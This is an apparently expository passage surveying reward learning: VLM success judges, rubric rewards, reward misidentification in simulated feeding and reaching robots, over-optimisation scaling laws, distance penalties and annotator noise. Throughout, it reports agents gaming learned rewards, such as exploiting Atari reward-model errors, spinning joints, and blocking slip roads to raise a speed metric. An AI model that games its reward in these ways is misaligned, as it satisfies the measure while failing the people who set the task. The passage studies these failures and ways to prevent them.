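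In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter threshold to real robot tasks such as scooping peanuts and drawing a circle. Their robot practises inside a model that generates video of the predicted results of its actions. A fine-tuned vision-language model picks out the successful attempts, and the policy learns to imitate them. The researchers checked the vision-language model's direct yes-or-no answers against their own labels for 40 attempts. It had accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of the attempts it accepted were failures that the robot would have learned to copy.

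They instead accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives. The threshold also rejects some good attempts, but this matters little when the robot can generate 500 attempts per task without moving. After two rounds, average success rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for a method that imitated only successful real-world attempts. The researchers did not train a policy without the threshold, so its contribution to the improvement is unknown. A threshold this strict would be a poor choice for a robot arm that learns from scratch and succeeds once a day.

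### Principles and rubrics for text

When the behaviour is text, a language model can judge it directly. One method gives the model two responses and a written principle, such as "choose the response that is less likely to help someone commit a crime", and asks which response fits the principle better. The model's answers then replace human comparisons in training a reward model. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* popularised this approach in 2022, using the model's answers to teach harmlessness and human comparisons to teach helpfulness.

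A rubric divides the description into separate criteria. A language model checks each one, and a program adds up the results:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose a rubric for summaries of Reddit posts gives 5 points for naming the writer's problem, 3 for including their question and 2 for saying how long the problem has lasted. A rambling summary that covers all three points but adds a divorce that isn't in the post scores 1.0, while a short, accurate one that leaves out the duration scores 0.8.

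The rubric's author can read it, notice that nothing penalises invention, and add a 5-point penalty. The second summary then earns 0.5. The main advantage of a rubric is that it is much easier to read than the weights of a reward model. But the new criterion works only if the language model detects that the post never mentions a divorce. A policy can therefore earn undeserved reward either because the rubric has a gap or because the judge applies it wrongly, and rewriting the rubric fixes only the gap.

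Liang and colleagues' robot experiments show how much a judge's errors can harm training. RoboReward learned from a written scale on which picking up the wrong object clearly does not deserve a 5, the top score. But when they used it to train their arm, RoboReward often gave that mistake a 5. The high score also ended the attempt, so the arm learned to repeat it. The arm reached 55% success on the simple task, compared with 85% under Robometer, and stayed at 20% on the two-stage task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, whose designers meant it to score finished attempts, not to decide during an attempt whether the robot was done.

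## When a reward fits the labels and still rewards the wrong behaviour

Suppose a robot arm has to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and every recorded attempt approaches from the front. Let $x$ be the spoon's position in centimetres on a line that runs from in front of the face to behind the head, with the mouth at 0. A suitable reward is the negative of the distance to the mouth. But a reward equal to $x$ itself, which grows as the spoon moves backwards, gives the same number everywhere in front of the face:

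| Where the spoon ends | Reward from distance, $-\lvert x \rvert$ | Reward from signed position, $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | 20 |

The two rewards predict the same answer to every comparison of the recorded attempts, so more of these comparisons cannot distinguish between them. An agent that maximises $x$ will move the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. This is a case of reward misidentification, in which a learned reward predicts held-out comparisons well but produces bad behaviour when an agent optimises it.

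### High accuracy, bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this error in a simulated feeding robot. They also studied a robot arm that reaches for a target and a robot that scratches an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they replaced anywhere from none to all of an expert policy's actions with random ones, producing 324 trajectories of very different quality. A program then compared every pair using the task's built-in reward, so the 52,326 labels contained no mistakes. The researchers trained some agents on the reward model fitted to these labels and others on the built-in reward.

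| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the built-in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The researchers ruled out poor training of the agents as the cause of these results. In all three tasks, agents trained on the learned reward collected more of it than the successful agents, which were trained on the built-in reward. In feeding, they averaged 277 points, against 124 for the successful agents. With the learned reward, the reaching arm folded up and spun very fast, and the scratching robot swung the end of its arm in circles near the itch.

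All 52,326 comparisons come from the same 324 trajectories, so they are less varied than one might expect from so many. In feeding, success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set, but more data made little difference in the other two tasks. The researchers also tested a running robot whose built-in reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed. With the full set of comparisons, the learned reward correctly ranked good running above bad, so the danger of rewarding the wrong behaviour is probably smaller when a single measured quantity determines the reward.

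### Distractors and missing information

The built-in reward for reaching depends only on distance to the target and motor effort. The reward model also received joint angles and speeds, which are distractor features, meaning inputs that don't affect the intended reward. In the training data, higher joint speed happened to correlate with slightly higher rewards, so the model learned a small positive weight for speed.

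A small weight on joint speed does little harm until an agent optimises the reward. Suppose the weight is 0.02 and the joints in the recorded attempts turn at up to 10 radians per second. Speed then adds at most 0.2 to the reward, which changes few comparisons between those attempts. An arm that spins its joints at 200 radians per second earns an extra 4, which may be more than it could earn by reaching the target.

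Removing the distractors greatly improved the reaching arm's performance, and each removal helped by about the same amount. Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot, because the misread feature there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward needs.

A reward model that lacks information causes a different error. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the feeding robot's reward model, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. When the reward model had all the relevant features, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. That is well above the 60% in the table, probably because the researchers used a larger network. An agent that could not observe the food but trained on the built-in reward still succeeded 99% of the time, so the policy did not need to observe the food.

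Another reason the scratching reward was hard to learn is that a scratch requires contact near the itch, movement since the last contact and limited force, all at once. The reward model received all the measurements but did not learn to combine them, even with more data and a larger network. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched.

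### How optimisation magnifies rare errors

A reward model learns from the behaviour of some reference policy, but its predictions matter most for the behaviour that the optimised policy favours. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this shift for training that penalises departures from the reference policy. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the reference policy gives answer $y$, $\hat r(y)$ the learned reward and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The best policy under the usual penalty is then

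$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the reward model gives 0 to nearly every answer but mistakenly gives 10 to a worthless one that the reference policy writes once in 10,000 attempts. With $\lambda = 1$, training multiplies that answer's frequency relative to the other answers by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so it makes up 69% of the new policy's answers. An accuracy test on ordinary answers would almost never include it.

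In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues recorded this kind of failure during training. They took the reward model from the best run in each of nine Atari games, stopped updating it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had learned alongside the model, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its game score collapsed while the predicted reward rose sharply.

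In most games, the reward models followed the true score well over about a minute of play, but less precisely over the length of a clip. Ibarz and colleagues think that agents exploited these errors in timing. For instance, if a model gives its reward just before the character picks up a key, an agent could collect that reward repeatedly by approaching the key without taking it.

Persistent reward hacking appeared only when feedback had stopped. While feedback continued, the game score sometimes fell as the predicted reward rose, but these drops were temporary. The 2017 Pong agent that played endless rallies had also learned from a reward model that received no new feedback.

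### What a close fit guarantees

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved how much a good fit on ordinary behaviour can guarantee. Their theorem assumes that the learned and intended rewards have a positive correlation $\rho$ over the situations and actions of a reference policy. A reward model that predicts well on data from that policy should meet this condition. Let $\Delta_{\text{learned}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{intended}}$ be a new policy's average gains over the reference policy, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

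$$\Delta_{\text{intended}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_{\text{learned}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how much the behaviour has changed. For each situation and action, divide how often it occurs under the new policy by how often it occurs under the reference policy. The average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1, is $\chi^2$. With a correlation of 0.9, the theorem gives these guarantees:

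| Average ratio | Gain in learned reward | Guaranteed gain in intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 17 | 2 | 0.28 |
| 101 | 3 | −1.51 |

The policy in the last row has the highest learned reward, but its intended reward could be up to 1.5 standard deviations below the reference policy's. It could also be higher, since a negative guarantee means only that the theorem no longer rules out a policy worse than the reference. A correlation of 0.99 would raise the last guarantee to 1.6, but the guarantee would become negative again if the average ratio reached 1,001.

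The theorem also requires that the new policy does only things the reference policy sometimes does. If no recorded attempt puts the spoon behind the head, the guarantee doesn't cover a robot that does so, however high the correlation. Even within the safe range, a better policy may not exist. Calculating $\rho$ exactly requires knowing the intended reward, so in practice a user has to estimate $\rho$.

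### Over-optimisation curves

Training often improves behaviour at first, then makes it worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this problem in language models. Human answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of texts, then optimised text for the smaller models and measured how the large one scored it.

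They optimised the text either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. To measure how far the result had moved from the original policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. With $d$ as its square root, these formulas fit the large model's score:

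$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$\alpha$ represents the early benefit and $\beta$ the damage that builds up later. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ sampling helps most at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers, and the benefit is gone at $d = 4$. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

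Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest gain from best-of-$n$ sampling was roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$. If it were exactly proportional, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise it by only about 9%. The formula also implies that the KL divergence a policy can safely reach grows only with $\log M$.

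The slow growth is better established than the exact formula. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, while $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ fitted much worse. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they used no human judgements.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories. Their reward models were language models that read two stories and picked the better one. Some gave only a verdict, while others reasoned in writing first. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with a larger reference judge more often than the verdict-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge. The average gap was 126 Elo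 points, enough for the better policy to win about 67% of the time.

The same mismatch appeared during the training of a single reasoning judge. A version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Policies also got worse after their peak. By the end of training, they had lost an average of 130 Elo points with reasoning judges and 60 with the other judges.

These results depend heavily on the reference judge, which gave only verdicts and may share the preferences of judges built the same way. When a different, much larger model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it chose those from policies trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 pairs, which is close to chance. Highly rated stories could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge's best policy began with the same line. The study is good evidence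 that choosing a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test can lead to the wrong choice, but weak evidence that reasoning makes a judge worse.

Answer quality does not always rise and then fall as optimisation increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that is wrong by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks all answers correctly, so choosing the best of more answers does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

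In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that further training on the learned reward lowered the intended reward in 19.3% of 30,400 small simulated cases. They explain this with geometry. If each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and the total reward rises as the policy moves in that direction. If the learned and intended rewards point less than 90° apart, early training normally raises both. But once the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, which may lower the intended reward.

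### Feedback on new behaviour

Tien and colleagues tried collecting comparisons throughout training, as the 2017 procedure did and as the Atari results suggest doing, but it did not work. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, had the program compare them with one another and with the older trajectories, and then updated the reward model and the policy. The policies remained poor even though the reward model's test error stayed very low.

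The difference may come from how the two groups collected comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues used short clips and 500 rounds of training, whereas Tien and colleagues compared whole trajectories, which makes it harder to tell which moments went wrong. Neither group tested this explanation. Continued feedback is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the reward model will recover from an early mistake. Relying on it would also be dangerous with a real feeding robot, because the robot would have to swing a spoon behind somebody's head before anyone could reject the behaviour.

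### Staying close to a reference policy

A penalty for moving away from a reference policy limits how far an agent can exploit errors in the reward. The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, is hard to choose. In the example of the worthless answer, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 reduces that answer's share from 69% to 1.5% but also weakens the incentive to write good answers.

Too strong a penalty can make the stories much worse. Raychev and colleagues tested five penalty strengths with a verdict-only judge, and the weakest produced the stories that the reference judge rated highest. Ratings peaked at 1,122 Elo points with the weakest penalty and at no more than about 380 with the strongest. An even weaker penalty might have done harm, but they did not test one.

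Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. For a given distance from the original policy, the large model's score was the same with or without the penalty. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

In tasks with many steps, the penalty also needs a suitable measure of distance. The usual measure compares the actions that two policies choose in the same situation, which can miss harmful behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues show this with a simulated device that gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the device learned to give slightly less each time. Each action looked normal, but over many steps the patient's blood sugar went far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on $\chi^2$ over the situations that the policy reaches, as in their theorem, detects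 this drift.

They tested both kinds of penalty on simulated tasks with flawed handwritten rewards. In the traffic task, the reward was the average speed of all cars, and self-driving cars maximised it by blocking the slip roads so that motorway traffic could flow freely. The table shows the intended reward, in thousands for traffic and insulin. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Training | Traffic | Insulin | Pandemic restrictions |
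|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
| Penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| Intended reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Both penalties prevented the disaster, but only the one that also covered situations clearly improved on the reference policy in the insulin task. In the pandemic task, even that penalty achieved little of the possible improvement. Both methods also had an advantage they would lack in practice, because the researchers chose the best strength for each penalty using the intended reward, which a real user doesn't have. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) has since built on their framework.

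Tien and colleagues had less success with a penalty for leaving the training data. They trained a classifier to distinguish the recorded behaviour from the agent's and used it to estimate how far apart the two were. The agent exploited errors in the classifier as well as in the reward, and performance got worse. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a classifier but kept updating it during training, which may be why their penalty worked better.

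### Pessimism and early stopping

Another approach is to give little reward where the reward model is uncertain, for example by using the lowest prediction in an ensemble instead of the average. If three networks predict 8, 7 and 1 for an unfamiliar action, the agent receives 1 rather than 5.3.

Aouad and colleagues cite earlier research in which ensembles and other pessimistic methods reduced over-optimisation. One of the cited studies, by Eisenstein and colleagues in 2023, found that ensembles did not eliminate it. The feeding robot shows one reason why. If all three networks learn from attempts that approach from the front, they may all learn the signed position. If they do, they will all predict a high reward behind the head, and the lowest prediction will be as wrong as the average.

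Karwowski and colleagues use a pessimistic rule for when to stop training. The user sets an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the learned and intended rewards. Training stops when the gain in learned reward per unit of change in behaviour falls below $\sin\theta$ times the highest possible rate. With a limit of 30°, for instance, it stops when the rate falls below half the maximum. Up to that point, training cannot have lowered any reward within that angle of the learned one.

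In their simulations, this rule prevented every fall in the intended reward. It also gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward within the limit might start to fall. If the real angle is larger than the user assumed, the rule no longer protects against these falls. The method also requires an estimate of how often the policy takes each action in each state, which is hard to obtain for a large task.

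A simpler approach is to stop after a fixed amount of training, but the right amount varies. With the same reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues' largest policy peaked after about 130 steps, a medium-sized one after about 320, and the two smallest near the end of a run of about 460 steps. Someone therefore has to check the behaviour itself at several points during training.

### Broader data

Broader data can prevent a reward model from learning the wrong reward, while the other remedies limit the damage from one. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid tasks to test this. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms down when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water is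 as good a sign of success as reaching the goal. A reward model trained on these recordings may therefore reward the agent for standing still anywhere.

Their method selects the trajectory whose position in a ranking would reveal most about the reward. The annotator places it among the earlier ones with a few comparisons, and the program infers how it compares with the rest. With the same number of questions, the average score rose from 8.7 to 17.7 in a task where the agent had to cross a row of lava, mainly because fewer runs learned the wrong goal. The improvement was negligible in a task where the agent had to find a door. Each result averages only five runs, so the statistical evidence is weak, and the researchers expect the method to be sensitive to wrong answers.

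Better selection is still limited to what the recordings contain. For the feeding robot, one simulated attempt that ends 20 centimetres behind the head could expose the error. The signed reward predicts that people will almost certainly prefer this attempt to one that stops at the mouth, and any annotator would disagree. But somebody has to think to include such an attempt before the robot's training produces one.

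## Mistaken, inconsistent and inattentive answers

The feeding robot learned the wrong reward even though its labels came from a program and contained no mistakes. Human annotators do make mistakes. Some are random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, which are equally likely on any pair of clips and mostly slow learning down. Structured errors occur when an annotator is wrong more often about certain behaviour or judges by a standard that differs from the intended reward. These errors can teach the wrong reward however many answers people give.

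### Random slips

Suppose an annotator prefers clip 1 with probability $p$ but presses the wrong key with probability $e$ on every question. The program records "clip 1" if the annotator prefers clip 1 and presses the right key, or prefers clip 2 and slips:

$$p_{\text{recorded}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

The last column of the table shows the reward difference that the Bradley–Terry model infers from the recorded answers.

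| Slip rate | Recorded preference when the true one is 0.9 | Inferred reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.42 | −0.32 |

At a 20% slip rate the preference is weaker but still in the right direction, and at 60% it is reversed. Carelessness alone can't explain a rate of 60%, since someone who guesses every time is wrong only half the time. It must have a systematic cause, such as swapped keys or a misread instruction.

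When the slip rate $e$ is below 50%, collecting more answers can make up for the slips. For two clips of nearly equal quality, slips multiply the number of answers needed by about $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is 2.8 at a slip rate of 20% and 25 at 40%.

Slips also shrink large reward differences more than small ones. If people prefer an intact glass to a broken one 99% of the time, the true difference is 4.60, and a 20% slip rate reduces it to 1.35. If they prefer a crumb-free table 60% of the time, the true difference is 0.41, and the same slip rate reduces it only to 0.24. Breaking the glass is actually 11 times as bad as leaving the crumb, but the answers make it seem less than 6 times as bad. If the slip rate is known, including it in the formula corrects for this. The 2017 team did so by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

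In experiments, slips can do far more damage than this arithmetic suggests. Cao and colleagues had a program answer questions about a simulated arm pressing a button and flipped some of its answers at random. An earlier method called MRN succeeded 16% of the time when 10% of the answers were flipped, and 2.3% of the time when 15% were flipped. The formula describes the average of many answers to one question, but a reward model usually gets a single answer per pair and can memorise the wrong ones. Its errors then change what the agent does, and therefore which clips the annotator sees next.

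Wrong answers do less harm in other tasks, so an error rate that is tolerable in one task may ruin training in another. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated running robot with PEBBLE. Its average score was 635 with 10% of answers flipped, 584 with 20% and 466 with 30%.

### Five simulated annotators

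*B-Pref* provides five simulated annotators to test methods against more than one kind of fault. Each differs in one way from a perfect annotator, who always picks the clip with the higher total reward.

| Annotator | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Random | Follows the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it errs mainly on close pairs |
| Short-sighted | Counts each step 10% less than the step after it |
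| Slipping | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if neither clip earns a minimum reward |
| Indifferent | Calls the clips equal if their totals are close |

The short-sighted annotator gives the first step of a 50-step clip only 0.6% as much weight as the last. If the arm breaks a glass early and then wipes neatly, this annotator barely takes the broken glass into account.

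The random and slipping annotators make different kinds of mistakes. The random annotator's errors fit the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts mistakes on close pairs. As Cao and colleagues point out, the slipping annotator is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a close one, and no reward function can explain those answers.

PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method often did poorly with these two annotators, but both did well with the skipping and indifferent ones. On harder tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, the skipping and indifferent annotators even produced better agents than the perfect annotator. This is probably because the perfect annotator has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally bad, so the reward model learns a distinction that hardly matters. Buttons for "tie" and "can't tell" may therefore improve the reward as well as make the work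 less frustrating.

### Errors that follow the behaviour

People's mistakes depend on the clips they are comparing. They are more likely to confuse two similar clips than two very different ones, and a robot that moves jerkily may look worse than it is. Li and colleagues simulated such errors by flipping the answers on selected pairs. Depending on the test, they chose pairs of similar clips, pairs that differed in the size of the motor torques, pairs the reward model was least certain about, or pairs that met a combination of these criteria.

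The tests of these errors mainly used RIME, a 2024 method that filters out suspicious answers. RIME compares each answer with the reward model's own prediction, keeps those that roughly agree and reverses some that strongly disagree. This works when the model is already confident. If the model gives clip 1 a 95% chance of being preferred and the recorded answer is clip 2, the loss is 3.0, compared with 0.05 had the answer been clip 1, so the error is easy to detect. If the model gives clip 1 only a 55% chance, the two losses are 0.80 and 0.60, which are too close to separate wrong answers from right ones reliably.

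The table compares RIME with PEBBLE, which has no filter, when 30% of the answers are wrong. The figures are average scores over five runs.

| Which answers are wrong | Running robot, RIME | Running robot, PEBBLE | Four-legged robot, RIME | Four-legged robot, PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 473 | 466 | 313 | 130 |
| Pairs the model is unsure about | 182 | 322 | 195 | 146 |
| Unsure pairs that also look similar | 295 | 514 | 156 | 154 |

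With random errors, the filter more than doubled the four-legged robot's score. When the errors occurred in similar pairs for which the model's predictions were uncertain, that advantage disappeared, and the running robot did much better without the filter.

The overall case against filtering is weaker than Li and colleagues suggest. They report that RIME was not the best of four methods in 94% of tests on the running robot, 63% on a walking robot and 56% on the four-legged one. But if all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so RIME did better than chance on two of the three robots. They also found that structured errors led to lower scores than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons at a 10% error rate. But each group of eight comparisons used the same five runs with random errors, so a few lucky runs could account for many of the 20.

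Structured errors can also do less harm than random ones. Li and colleagues asked a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters which of two images showed a more upright pole on a cart. It was wrong 46% of the time, yet the agent ended with a score of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of answers was wrong at random. Most of the model's mistakes involved poles at almost the same angle, where a wrong answer does little harm. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the reward, which also depends on how much worse the wrongly preferred clips are.

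### When most labels contradict the score

In some human datasets, wrong answers seem to outnumber right ones. Yang and colleagues checked people's comparisons of a simulated hand turning a pen, one of the Adroit tasks, and found that 60% of the answers in one dataset and 55% in another contradicted the benchmark's reward. They treat these answers as noise and conclude that label quality is the main limit on their method's performance in these tasks. In a separate test on the four-legged robot, they flipped answers at random, and all the methods they compared got worse as the share of flipped answers approached 50%.

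Carelessness is a poor explanation for the human answers, since guessing would contradict the reward only about 50% of the time. Chance might explain the excess if the datasets are small. With 100 guesses, for example, the probability of contradicting the reward at least 60 times is about 3%, and the probability of doing so at least 55 times is about 18%. If chance is not the reason, either people were applying a different standard or the reward within a short clip is a poor measure of what they were asked to judge. A hand that has just begun a good turn may have earned little reward so far, and the delivery-game experiments suggest that people take future prospects into account.

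The trained hands still scored 70 and 89 on the benchmark's scale. But Yang and colleagues' method also imitated the recorded behaviour in these tasks, which may have contributed more to the scores than the answers did.

Cao and colleagues report more direct evidence of a different standard. In some comparisons, most of their five volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Slips would rarely lead most people to the same choice, and the volunteers could see the totals, so this shows that people sometimes depart from the score on purpose. Cao and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

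Asking the same question twice would help to distinguish occasional mistakes from guessing and from consistent use of a different standard. Someone with a firm preference who answers wrongly 20% of the time will give matching answers in 68% of cases, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Someone who guesses will match 50% of the time, and someone who consistently applies a different standard will match nearly every time. If people consistently contradict a benchmark's score, their answers may be a better guide to the intended reward than the score.

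### Encouragement that becomes a trap

Annotators can also distort a reward by trying to help. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, annotators rewarded promising exploration, which led the agent to repeat the same behavior.

A teacher who praises a first attempt means "keep going" and will expect more next time. The reward model has no record of that intention, so it learns to give the movement a high reward whenever it occurs.

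Suppose annotators reward the table-cleaning arm for reaching towards the cloth, because at first it does nothing else useful. The reward model learns to give 1 point for each reach and 10 for a wiped table. Each answer was sensible as encouragement, but in an episode long enough for 50 reaches, the arm can earn 50 points by repeatedly reaching and pulling back, and only about 11 by picking up the cloth and wiping the table.

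Potential shaping avoids this problem because the agent loses as much reward by pulling back as it gains by reaching. But annotators who want to encourage an agent praise the promising movement and rarely penalise the retreat as heavily. Asking them which clip comes closer to the finished task is safer than asking which deserves encouragement. Later comparisons can also correct the reward if the early praise is removed from the training data or given less weight.

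### A slightly wrong model of the annotator

Every method of fitting a reward assumes a formula for how people choose, and no formula is exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examined how much a small error in the formula can change the inferred reward. They studied demonstrations, but much of their reasoning should also apply to comparisons, since these are also choices that depend on the person's reward.

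Their first theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. It shows that for any assumed formula and any recorded demonstrations, there is a possible demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the formula predicts but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

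For example, suppose a person can turn a dial to any position between 0 and 1. If the person has reward A, the formula predicts that all positions are equally likely. But the real person stops in one stretch of the dial, one millionth wide, 100 times as often as predicted. This quirk affects only 0.01% of their choices, and the KL divergence between their behaviour and the formula is below 0.0005. But if the recorded position lies in that stretch, the learner underestimates its probability under reward A by a factor of 100. With 20 recordings like this in different situations, the factor is $10^{40}$, and the learner may choose a completely different reward.

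Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the quirks have to coincide with the recorded actions. Their second theorem gives a limit on the error for better-behaved cases:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\text{person} \,\Vert\, \text{formula})\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ contains the true reward's parameters and $\tilde\theta$ contains the inferred ones. The KL divergence is averaged over the situations the person encounters. If $c = 0.5$ and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, or a typical error of at most 0.2. A better model of the person therefore lowers this limit on the error.

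The theorem requires strong log-concavity, meaning the logarithm of each choice's probability curves downwards, by at least $c$, as the reward's parameters change. Roughly, if a higher value for chocolate makes someone less likely to pick vanilla, an even higher value must not make them more likely to pick it again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where this condition fails. In their tests on small grid worlds and a lunar landing game, which included data from real people, small errors in the model of the person did not cause large errors in the reward.

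For comparisons, the curvature depends on how close the choice is. With one unknown weight and two clips that differ by 1 in that feature, it is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first clip. That equals 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 when people agree 99% of the time, which would make the limit about 25 times looser. Answers to obvious questions therefore reveal little about the size of a weight, and any estimate from them depends heavily on the assumed rate of mistakes. The theorem also gives no general guarantee for neural-network reward models, because changes in their parameters affect the predicted choices much less regularly.

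### Weighting people instead of answers

If one annotator is less reliable than the others, a program can learn this from all of that person's answers together. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, fit a trust weight $\alpha_k$ for each annotator $k$ along with the reward:

$$P(\text{annotator } k \text{ prefers clip 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))}}$$

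This weight is the consistency level $\beta$ from the earlier formulas, except that it can also be negative. It grows for an annotator whose answers agree with the learned reward and shrinks towards zero for one who guesses. It becomes negative for an annotator who reliably picks the worse clip, and the program then reverses that person's answers. Annotators don't have to judge the same pairs.

In simulation, three annotators answered according to the true reward and a fourth gave the reverse answers. On a task where an arm sweeps a puck into a hole, the method reached about 85% success, RIME about half that, and PEBBLE almost none. A perfectly reversed annotator is an easy case for this method, and RIME was not designed for it. When the fourth annotator guessed instead, all the methods learned and the gap narrowed.

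The formula is ambiguous because reversing the reward and all the trust weights together leaves every predicted answer unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal trust and a reward of zero everywhere, so that the first update works like a majority vote. The method found the right direction in all 200 test runs when three annotators were reliable and one was reversed, but in none when one was reliable and three were reversed. It therefore can't correct a mistake that most annotators share, such as rewarding promising exploration.

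A single trust weight also can't describe an annotator who judges speed carefully but overlooks broken glasses. Hosseini and colleagues tested an alternative to trust weights that fits a slip rate for each annotator. On a walking robot with two reliable annotators, two who guessed and one whose answers were reversed, this version learned more slowly than trust weights and levelled off at a score of about 850, compared with about 950.

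Trust weights are riskier when annotators want different things. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer the faster of two clips and 40% always prefer the more careful one. Their pooled answers look like those of one person who prefers speed 60% of the time, or of one who always prefers it but answers wrongly 40% of the time. The fitted reward favours speed by a small margin, but an agent that maximises it will be fast every time. The minority who prefer care may get negative trust weights, and the program would then count their answers as further evidence for speed. Someone should therefore find out whether an annotator misread the instructions or disagrees before reversing that person's answers.

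Shi and colleagues worked out how much extra annotators can help in theory. Over $K$ rounds of practice with $M$ annotators, the total reward that their algorithm loses compared with the best policy grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

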